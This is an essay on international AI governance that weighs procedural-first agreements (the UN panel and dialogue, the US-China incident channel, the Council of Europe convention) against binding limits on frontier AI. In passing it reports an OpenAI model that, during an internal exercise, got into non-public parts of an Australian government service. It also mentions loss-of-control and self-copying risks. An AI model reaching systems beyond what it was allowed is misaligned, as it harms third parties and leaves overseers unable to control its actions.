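# The objection that procedural-first AI agreements defer binding limits until too late

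## Procedural duties, substantive limits and the AI agreements that exist

In the past three years, governments have made several international agreements on the development, testing and use of artificial intelligence. They have set up a scientific panel and a yearly conference at the United Nations, and a dialogue and an alert channel between the United States and China. They have also concluded a treaty through the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation. Nearly all of this concerns information and process. Governments meet, assess risks, share testing methods or warn each other of accidents. No international agreement limits how capable an AI system may become, how much computing power developers may use to train one, or how fast they may move from one model to the next.

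Supporters of starting with procedural duties and adding binding limits later think treaties normally develop this way. Critics object that agreements that begin with procedure tend to remain procedural, and that AI is improving too quickly for limits to be adopted in time. The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Two questions that the debate confuses

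A procedural obligation is a duty concerning information or process, such as reporting, notifying, consulting, assessing or meeting, that does not restrict the activity itself. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated in the months after Chernobyl, a state must alert other countries to an accident whose radiation could reach them, but it may keep running its reactors. An AI counterpart would be a duty to tell other governments when a model escapes its developer's control, with the developer still free to train and sell the model.

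A substantive limit restricts the activity itself. Parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may not explode nuclear devices in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, however openly they report their plans. For AI, a substantive limit might be a cap on training compute (the computation used to train a model), a ban on a kind of system, or a limit on how fast capabilities grow.

A procedural duty differs from a substantive limit in that a government or company that complies with it in full may still go ahead with its plans. This doesn't depend on how strict the rule is, since a duty to hand over complete test results before every release could be a heavy burden, while a compute cap could be so high that it affects nobody. The line can be fine, as in safety testing. If a developer must test a model but may release it whatever the result, the duty is procedural, but if a failed test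 blocks the release, it is a substantive limit.

A rule is binding if it is obligatory under international law. Both procedural obligations and substantive limits can be binding or non-binding.

| | Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural** | Nuclear accident convention (1986); most of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) | UN arms register, to which states report weapons transfers if they choose; US-China channel for AI incidents (2026) |
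| **Substantive** | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963); for frontier AI, nothing | Pause in nuclear testing (1958–61); US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons (2024) |

The non-binding limits in the table matter because a real restriction does not need a treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in 1958 through parallel announcements, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement restricts a use of AI, though it has no legal force.

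People can also mistake a binding agreement for a substantive one. A politician who calls for "binding rules on AI" could get a treaty that only obliges states to file reports, and it would meet the demand as worded. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, the best-known case, states have a legal duty to submit targets but no legal duty to meet them. An AI agreement can therefore be binding without answering the critics' complaint, which is that the table has no entry for a binding substantive limit on frontier AI. Domestic and regional law does contain some substantive limits. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it applies only to the EU market.

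A procedural-first agreement starts with procedural obligations and leaves substantive limits to a later decision. Escalation here means the step from procedural obligations to substantive limits, not the worsening of a conflict, as it usually does in diplomacy. The classic vehicle is the framework convention, a treaty that sets goals, institutions and procedures and leaves specific duties to later treaties, known as protocols. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state can join the framework without accepting any later limits. Under pledge and review, the method used in the Paris Agreement, there are no common limits, and each state chooses its own target and must report on it.

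States may later build stronger rules on a first agreement, or it may turn out to be the most they ever accept. Nobody can tell which when it is signed, and waiting to find out may be risky for AI because of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A short takeoff lasts months or less, and a long one lasts many years. A protocol that takes five years to negotiate would come in time for a long takeoff but after a short one had ended.

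### Forums for discussion

The United Nations has the widest membership and imposes the lightest duties. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating two bodies that cover only non-military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research each year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Their work must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which the Panel presents its work.

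The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states came, according to the UN count cited in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns. They describe the Dialogue as the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, its purpose is for governments and others to discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned. This hardly amounts to a procedural obligation by the definition above, because no state has to attend, report or open anything to the Panel's inspection.

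The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The first scheduled opportunity to revisit the mandate is the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both bodies. The review is planned for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

Governments' statements in Geneva give some idea of where the Dialogue might go if it grew. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements split over human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked and the Group of 77 and China did not mention. They contained very little about a forum to keep AI development from endangering peace or security. The recurring theme was universal access to AI technology, which the three scholars thought could produce actual commitments. A Dialogue that escalated along those lines would oblige states to spread AI more widely, a respectable aim that has little to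 do with limits on frontier AI.

China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization has a similar emphasis. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, with Shanghai as the intended headquarters, and presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries.

Agreement is weakening even on procedure. On 25 November 2026 the UN reported that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, had approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would affirm the UN's role in convening countries on the non-military use of AI in development, and it covers support for the Panel and the Dialogue. It would not set any limits on AI. The United States objected that it favoured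 particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, for the EU, argued that it tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks had taken place, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funds for taking part in the second Dialogue. These disputes concern the venue, the sponsor and funding, so the vote is poor evidence of how states would vote on a limit. It does show that procedure can also be hard to agree on, only fifteen months after the Panel and the Dialogue were created without a vote.

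### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The arrangement between the United States and China involves far fewer states but matters more for frontier AI, because companies in those two countries train most of the leading models. It also comes closer to a duty to notify.

The US-China agreement on AI grew out of trade talks. In September 2026, at the eighth round of their economic consultations, the two countries held what China's commerce ministry described as their first dialogue on AI under that mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Officials of the two countries had met on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024, but reached no agreement. Later in September 2026, Xi and Donald Trump met in Washington and agreed on a standing dialogue about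 risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

The two governments published separate accounts that differ in wording. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council kept the term AI and wrote "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel is in the non-binding column because it rests only on these two parallel political statements.

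It is also uncertain how much the channel obliges either government to do. A telephone line lets a government give warning, but a duty to warn requires some description of the events that call for it, and none has appeared. In September, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing public on who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

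In June 2026 an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published anything that settles whether Washington should tell Beijing about an event like that, which involved an American model and a third country's computers. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is cited by EconoTimes, worries that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack because the two have no shared criteria for giving notice or responding.

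The Chinese side apparently meant to settle some of this in November. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to Chinese state television, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators who said there had been too little time in September for specifics. It said the next round should take up what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour is a serious loss of control. The governments would also have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen when a side fails to report. An agreement on those points would turn the channel into a full procedural obligation, with a consequence for breach, but it would not limit what either country could build.

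It is unclear whether that exchange took place, and the public record shows no completed session. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the contacts so far as technical-level conversations and said there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later the governments had still not given a date. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. The article, by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A procedural duty at that stage can become a substantive limit, depending on what happens when a system fails a test.

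The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November could be counted as the exchange, but it is hard to see it as a working session on incident thresholds. Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and it also had to cover trade, farm exports and the Strait of Hormuz.

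### What Shenzhen added

The Shenzhen summit produced two thin statements about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Bessent went further the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should have no autonomy in major military actions.

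If both sides accept that description, the pledge is a substantive limit. It rules out a way of using AI and goes beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the pledge so far rests on one official's television interview, and nobody has published a text or explained what makes an action "major". Xiong (2026) republished the account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. It says Xi urged both countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military pledge.

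It would not restrict frontier development in any case. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent. Washington was thus limiting a rival's compute unilaterally while showing no interest in a shared limit, and it has not agreed to any restrictions on its own AI hardware. Its objection to a shared limit cannot be that restrictions on AI hardware are unworkable in principle.

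### A binding treaty without a capability limit

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence comes closest to binding international law on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024, but signatories take on its duties only when they ratify it. Countries outside Europe can join, though China took no part in the negotiations.

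Parties must ensure that AI activities within the treaty's scope respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must maintain a system for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and they must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly afterwards. Some provisions, such as those on privacy and non-discrimination, go beyond process and concern results, but their general wording leaves each government wide discretion over the means.

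One provision comes close to a limit by requiring each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. But a government that considers the question and decides against both has met this duty. The convention's scope is also narrow. It excludes national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly exempts research and development before release. Much of what worries people about frontier AI happens during training and internal testing, before the convention's main duties begin. Each party may either apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or take other measures to the same end.

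The convention is therefore binding, but it would allow a party's companies to train a model of any size or ability. A newspaper could accurately call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and a reader could easily conclude that substantive limits were already in place.

### First step or last

None of these arrangements contains a date, a threshold or a procedure for moving from talks to limits on frontier AI. Participants sometimes speak as if that move were coming. Yuyuan Tantian treats shared definitions of risk as the precondition for discussing more complex rules, and Bessent told his New York audience that as AI advances, so will the need to "engage in new areas of risk management". Trump had signalled in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. In Shenzhen, on the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he opposed global regulation that could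 constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

A panel, a yearly conference, an alert line and a treaty on risk assessment could exist in the early years of a regime that later grew strong, or in a regime that never went any further. The parties to the debate can therefore agree on every fact about these arrangements and still disagree about whether stronger ones will follow.

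## The objection: why the first agreement may be the last

Critics of procedural-first agreements rely on six premises, though they seldom state all of them.

1. A procedural agreement leaves governments and companies free to go on developing AI.
2. Escalation needs fresh consent from states, and any state can refuse it.
3. States take years or decades to give that consent.
4. Dangerous AI capabilities will arrive sooner than that.
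5. Nobody will be able to undo the harm afterwards.
6. Either states would have accepted substantive limits earlier, or the procedural agreement displaced an effort that would have produced them.

Premises 1 and 2 form the ceiling claim. A first agreement is a ceiling if it becomes the most that states ever accept, rather than a floor on which they later build stronger rules. The premises show only that states can refuse stronger rules, so critics also need reasons to think that states will refuse them. Premises 3 to 5 form the clock claim, which is that limits would come too late even if every state eventually agreed to them.

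Either claim can be true without the other. If governments reliably moved from reports to limits after ten years, but a short takeoff began in the fifth year, there would be no ceiling and the limits would still be late. If AI progress slowed greatly, governments would have plenty of time but might still never go beyond reports. The two problems also need different remedies. A voting rule that stops one state from blocking a limit makes a ceiling less likely but does not speed up ratification.

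### What the premises need

The first premise is true by definition, and the second follows from how framework conventions work, even when advocates plan the protocols in advance. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, Cass-Beggs and others have suggested a framework convention on AI with nine potential protocols. A state could join that convention without accepting any of the protocols.

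Defenders of gradual treaty-making largely accept that it is slow. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, argue that states take on strong obligations only when they trust an institution, and that this trust usually builds slowly. The European Court of Human Rights, one of their success stories, found its first violation about 18 years after governments adopted the convention that created it. They consider the gradual route the most politically promising one for climate change, but add that it is not guaranteed to cut emissions fast enough. The more a defense of procedural-first AI agreements relies on trust, the more it depends on how fast AI progresses, which forecasters disagree about.

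The fifth premise makes delay far more serious than it is in most treaties. A late limit on an ordinary pollutant still prevents some of the damage, but a late limit on AI would prevent very little if people had already lost control of a system they could not switch off. Someone who expects AI accidents to be severe but recoverable can accept the other premises and conclude only that delay is harmful.

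To show that a procedural agreement deferred binding limits, a critic has to say what would have happened without it. This is the sixth premise, which critics usually leave out. Suppose, for illustration, that a procedural agreement has a 60% chance of leading to limits, and that half of those limits come in time. The chance of timely limits is then 30%, so a critic can correctly say that this route will probably fail. But if a campaign for immediate limits would succeed only 10% of the time, starting with procedure is still three times as likely to work. If the campaign would succeed half the time, starting with procedure lowers the chance of timely limits by 20 percentage points.

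### How a floor turns into a ceiling

Many international bodies decide by consensus, so the member that wants least can hold the others to what it will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme. If four of five states would accept a cap on training compute but the fifth would accept only a duty to report, the five will adopt the duty to report. The fifth state keeps its veto at every later meeting, and a larger membership is more likely to include such a state.

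The other four can bypass it by adopting a protocol among themselves. This works if the fifth state is a minor developer of AI, but not if it is the United States or China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Majority voting would not solve this, because a state that expects to lose the vote can leave or never join, so the two leading countries in frontier AI have something close to a veto under any voting rule.

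Governments also earn political credit for signing something. Voters who worry about AI may not distinguish a duty to report from a cap, and once their leaders have signed a treaty, the pressure for a stronger one can fade. Gollier and Tirole (2015), in *Negotiating Effective Institutions Against Climate Change*, predicted that pledge and review would bring "appealing promises and renewed victory statements" while countries went on waiting for a real deal.

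But publicity can also put pressure on a government. Bodansky and Diringer point out that non-binding arrangements can raise public awareness, start domestic policy debates and create a sense of political obligation. Campaigners can quote a leader who has endorsed guardrails on television. Gollier and Tirole themselves acknowledged that if the climate pledges proved ambitious enough, negotiators could test the countries' sincerity by turning the pledges into commitments. A sincere country would gain from having all the others committed too. AI agreements give campaigners and negotiators less to use, because they have not asked any government to set a target, whereas a climate pledge usually contains one that others can hold the country to.

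Meanwhile the AI industry keeps investing in chips, data centres and electricity supply, and a cap would hurt the investors, employees and customers who depend on them. A new coal-fired power plant similarly makes later emissions cuts more expensive for decades and gives its owners and workers a reason to oppose them. Scher and colleagues add that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that AI hardware will spread and bottlenecks in the chip supply chain will loosen, which would make it harder for inspectors to check compliance with a limit.

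The industry's growth is probably the strongest of the ceiling mechanisms, but it would be a problem whatever caused the delay. The industry would grow just as fast with no agreement, so its growth is an argument against a procedural agreement only if that agreement kept a limit from being adopted. Not every company that grows becomes an opponent, either, since some may come to favour a rule that they can meet more easily than their rivals can.

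### The waiting game

States that expect to negotiate limits later may also spend the intervening years strengthening their bargaining position, and so make the problem worse.

Beccherle and Tirole modeled this formally in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (2010), which the *Journal of Public Economics* published in 2011. Their model has two regions and two periods. In the first, each region chooses how lax to make its environmental policy. A lax policy, such as building coal plants, makes later emissions cuts more expensive. In the second, the regions bargain over their emissions and a payment from one to the other. If the talks fail, each region emits as much as suits it.

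Each region's result from the bargaining depends on its fallback, meaning how well off it would be if the talks failed. A region gets its fallback plus a share of whatever the two gain by agreeing. Writing α for region A's share, which measures its bargaining power:

A's result = A's fallback + α × (joint value of a deal − A's fallback − B's fallback)

Collecting the terms gives:

A's result = (1 − α) × A's fallback − α × B's fallback + α × joint value of a deal

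Region A therefore benefits from anything that makes its own fallback better or B's fallback worse. A lax policy in the first period makes B's fallback worse, because A would then pollute more if the talks failed. B will concede more to avoid that outcome. Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect. It is strongest when A has a lot of bargaining power and B suffers badly from pollution.

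A weak region behaves in a similar way for a different reason. When α is close to zero, a deal leaves the region little better off than its fallback, so it prepares for a world without one. It would emit more in that world and have less use for clean equipment, so it invests less in that equipment now. The paper also covers cases in which each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last. In those cases, a region that locks in high emissions makes other regions' emissions more damaging, which pushes those regions to cut them.

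Putting off the negotiation therefore raises emissions even after the regions have reached a deal, compared with agreeing at the start. Whether it also raises them compared with never negotiating depends on the case. In the paper's example of investment in clean equipment, the regions invest as much as they would with no talks in prospect, and the later deal reduces pollution. In an example where regions sell pollution permits in advance, the extra permits exactly cancel the deal's reduction. In other cases, pollution ends up higher than if no talks had been planned. The model shows that a promise of later talks can do harm, but it does not show how often it will.

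Gollier and Tirole applied the argument to pledge and review shortly before the 2015 Paris conference. They compared the system to an income tax that lets each household decide how much to pay. They argued that countries that stayed dependent on carbon would be well placed to demand compensation for joining a binding agreement later.

An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with AI, though it is only an analogy because it involves percentage cuts rather than the fallbacks and payments in the economists' model. Suppose everyone expects a future treaty to cut each state's compute by 20% from its level at signing. A state with 100 units today would get a cap of 80. If it first builds up to 150 units, its cap would be 120, so it could make the required cut and still have more compute than it had before the talks began.

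| How the treaty sets the cap | Cap if the state stays at 100 | Cap if it first builds to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% below its level at signing | 80 | 120 |
| 20% below its level in a fixed earlier year, when it had 100 | 80 | 80 |
| The same cap of 90 for every state | 90 | 90 |

The table also contains the most direct reply. The state gains from building only because the cap depends on its level at signing, and negotiators can remove that incentive by basing the cap on an earlier year's level or by setting one cap for all. A purely procedural first agreement could record everyone's compute on a given date without limiting it. A state could still build to make itself harder to refuse, but the record would remove the easiest way to gain from delay. Beccherle and Tirole similarly write that if an ambitious climate treaty is out of reach, countries should at least agree to restrict the banking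 and advance sale of pollution permits.

Companies may already have done this with a climate rule. Under the Kyoto Protocol, they could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas that warms the climate about 11,000 times as much as carbon dioxide. According to Gollier and Tirole, such projects earned 46% of all the scheme's credits between 2005 and June 2012. The projects were so profitable that coolant manufacturers are thought to have built new factories to produce the gas and then destroy it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

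It is harder to say how much the waiting game matters for AI. States gain from it only if they build more than they otherwise would. American and Chinese companies already have commercial reasons to buy all the chips they can, so any extra building done with a future treaty in mind would be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition.

The waiting game and the claim that the first agreement will be a ceiling also make each other less plausible. A government that expects the talks to lead nowhere has no reason to manoeuvre now for a future bargain. In Beccherle and Tirole's model, the brinkmanship effect disappears when the regions never negotiate.

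### Whether taking part changes what states want

The waiting-game model takes each state's interests as given, but many defenders of gradual agreements think cooperation itself changes what states will accept. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, judged that deep cooperation on climate remained elusive, but that many partial efforts could build confidence and lead to larger emissions cuts. Not all economists share Tirole's low opinion of pledge and review. Harstad (2018) built a model in which technology, participation and the terms of the agreement affect one another, and used it to ask under what conditions pledge and review is desirable.

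*The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), by George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, criticises the idea that participation changes states' preferences. Supporters of this idea recommend starting with as many states as possible, including reluctant ones, and with weak obligations, consensus decisions and little enforcement. They expect regular meetings and shared science to gradually win over the reluctant states.

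The three scholars doubted this. A reluctant state that joins at the start has a say in every later decision and can use it to keep the obligations weak. A smaller group of willing states could instead begin with deeper commitments and admit others on those terms. Downs and his co-authors looked at the record of environmental agreements and found little evidence that the transformational design had produced deeper cooperation.

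That is a serious problem for anyone who defends a procedural start by pointing to treaties that grew stronger, because those treaties may have done so for other reasons, such as alarming new evidence or a cheap substitute for the harmful product. But the test also has a weakness, because states choose the design of their treaties. They are likely to pick a weak, inclusive format for the problems they disagree on most, and cooperation on those problems would probably have been shallow under any design. Starting instead with a few willing states is also less useful for AI, because the two states that matter most are rivals.

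### Who makes the objection about AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, makes the starkest version of the objection. Its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, discusses in a footnote the possibility that governments might prefer "to take smaller steps first", letting AI research continue while keeping open the option of stopping it. The drafters advise against this because they think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and are not confident that it will become much clearer before it is too late.

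This argument depends only on timing, so it would stand even if every government were willing to escalate eventually. It also undercuts a common reason for waiting, that better evidence will make agreement easier, since waiting gains nothing if the decisive evidence comes only with the disaster. MIRI's advice goes further than the objection to procedural-first agreements, since it would also rule out starting with a modest cap that let most research continue.

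Parties to the draft treaty could not develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. The drafters chose such broad wording because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. So that no single government could block changes, the treaty's executive council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority vote, and the head of its technical staff could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency. An emergency change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. These rules would bind only states that had already joined, so getting states to join would still be the hardest step.

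Scher and colleagues at MIRI set out the limits in more detail in November 2025. They would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are severe enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose training used about four times the permitted maximum. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise keep improving their models without using more compute.

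Their paper gives another reason to worry about delay, which is that the same amount of computation produces a more capable model as algorithms improve. A cap of 10^24 operations would therefore allow more dangerous systems in 2030 than in 2025. Governments that waited would have to agree on a lower cap to get the same protection, when their industries would have more to lose from it.

Even so, Scher and colleagues at MIRI also describe a way to reach the full agreement in stages. Their plan specifies the limits that the stages lead to, whereas a procedural-first agreement leaves open whether limits will follow and what they will be. Treaties with triggers, such as the conditional treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would go further by settling in advance what brings a limit into force.

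The same paper weakens the sixth premise by stating that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. If so, a government that starts with an alert channel has not passed up an available ban. MIRI could still argue that an alert channel uses up attention that might otherwise have built support for a ban, but that claim needs its own evidence.

A broader campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, sought limits directly. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people. It asked governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country should allow, with strong enforcement. The campaign left the choice of red lines to governments but gave examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself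 without human approval. It warned that meaningful human control of AI would become increasingly hard to keep in the coming years.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. The closest they had come was the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, but it involves only two countries and has no means of enforcement.

Critics can take this as confirmation that governments settle for dialogue when asked for limits. But it is also evidence that limits were not available, since the campaign asked for them openly, with a deadline and well-known supporters, and did not get them. The displacement argument would be much stronger if critics could name a government that had backed a limit on frontier AI and dropped it once it was offered a dialogue. The United States is not an example, given Trump's opposition to global AI rules.

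## The defence: why agree on procedure before limits

Defenders of procedural-first agreements conclude from the red lines campaign that it is best to take what governments will sign and build on it. That argument is about feasibility, but three others would apply even if every government were already willing to accept a cap: officials don't know enough to choose the right limit, they lack the means to enforce it, and they would find a mistaken one hard to undo. A final argument is that regular reporting slowly changes what governments and companies will accept.

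### What the main powers will sign

A cap on training compute would leave nearly all frontier training unchanged if the United States and China didn't join, however many other states ratified it. A duty to report incidents would at least cover the companies doing that training if both countries accepted it.

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* compares AI agreements with climate agreements. The Kyoto Protocol set strict, jointly negotiated targets, and the United States stayed out, whereas the looser Paris Agreement has more than 190 parties. The article suggests that the United States and China might be even less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate. For example, many Americans believe that more regulation would help Chinese firms.

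Defenders can also draw on the theory of soft law, meaning commitments that are non-binding, loosely worded or not subject to interpretation by an outside body. Soft law lets governments reach agreement more easily, give up less sovereignty and compromise with states that want something different. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) suggested that this flexibility may make soft law the better choice, although people often see it as a failure of international law. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) described a common way to include states with little money or expertise, which is to "start with a low obligational ante" and regulate more strictly as experience grows.

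A limit can also be soft law, though, as the 1958 pause in nuclear testing was. If governments mainly dislike legal obligation, critics can ask them for a non-binding limit. Feasibility is a reason to start with procedure only where governments object to the restriction itself. That seems to be the American position, since Bessent insisted that the country's laboratories must keep their lead.

Some defenders want much more than a dialogue. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio calls for mandatory incident reports, shared evaluation standards and independent testing of dangerous systems. Technical bodies would help review and strengthen these commitments over time, and political bodies could impose consequences on anyone who ignored them. Such an agreement would meet a good part of the critics' complaint, but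 it would also be much harder to get signed, so the feasibility argument supports Palacio's plan less strongly than it supports an alert line.

Critics reply that governments accept procedural duties because the duties change so little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who favours cuts to music budgets goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and to fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

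Governments also choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating ones they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties required little. The three political scientists therefore looked at a treaty's depth, which is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The US-China alert channel is shallower than the SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, but even a substantive limit like SALT II can be shallow. It cut the number of missile launchers and bombers while leaving room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%.

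A shallow agreement may still be better than nothing, as long as it does not get in the way of a deeper one. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that it sometimes will. Other scholars had treated hard and soft law almost entirely as alternatives or complements, but Shaffer and Pollack found that the two often work against each other. For instance, a government might answer a proposed compute cap by saying that the UN's Global Dialogue already deals with AI. Critics have no example of this yet, and until they do, feasibility is a good reason to sign a procedural agreement but not to stop asking for limits.

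### Learning which limits to set

Koremenos and her co-authors separate three things a government may not know: how other states are behaving, what the consequences of an action will be, and what other states want. Procedure can help with all three. Reports on compute show whether a rival is racing ahead, and joint tests show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A government that agrees to let inspectors in reveals something about its aims before they have inspected anything. Koremenos and her co-authors expect states to pool more information when they are less sure of the facts, but add that a state may have reasons not to share fully or honestly.

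Two AI companies have recently shown how disclosure can lead to a proposed limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits, based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for publishing the figures even though doing so went against its own interests.

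On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with the equivalent figures for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. A reporting duty would make such disclosures routine and give regulators a basis for any limit they wanted to set.

This argument's weakness is that it has no natural stopping point, because officials can always learn more from another year of reports. Defenders therefore need to say what finding would be enough for them to support a limit.

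In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a prominent defender of agreeing on procedure first, explained why he had backed transparency laws and why he had now seen enough to want more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 he already thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might itself act dangerously. But he could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and he feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

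Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and to report serious incidents. Legislators were meant to use this evidence later to write more precise rules. Anthropic backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026.

By June 2026 Amodei believed that the risks had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He thought its cybersecurity abilities had shown that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He now wanted the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test the models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which would be a substantive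 limit. He also worried that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

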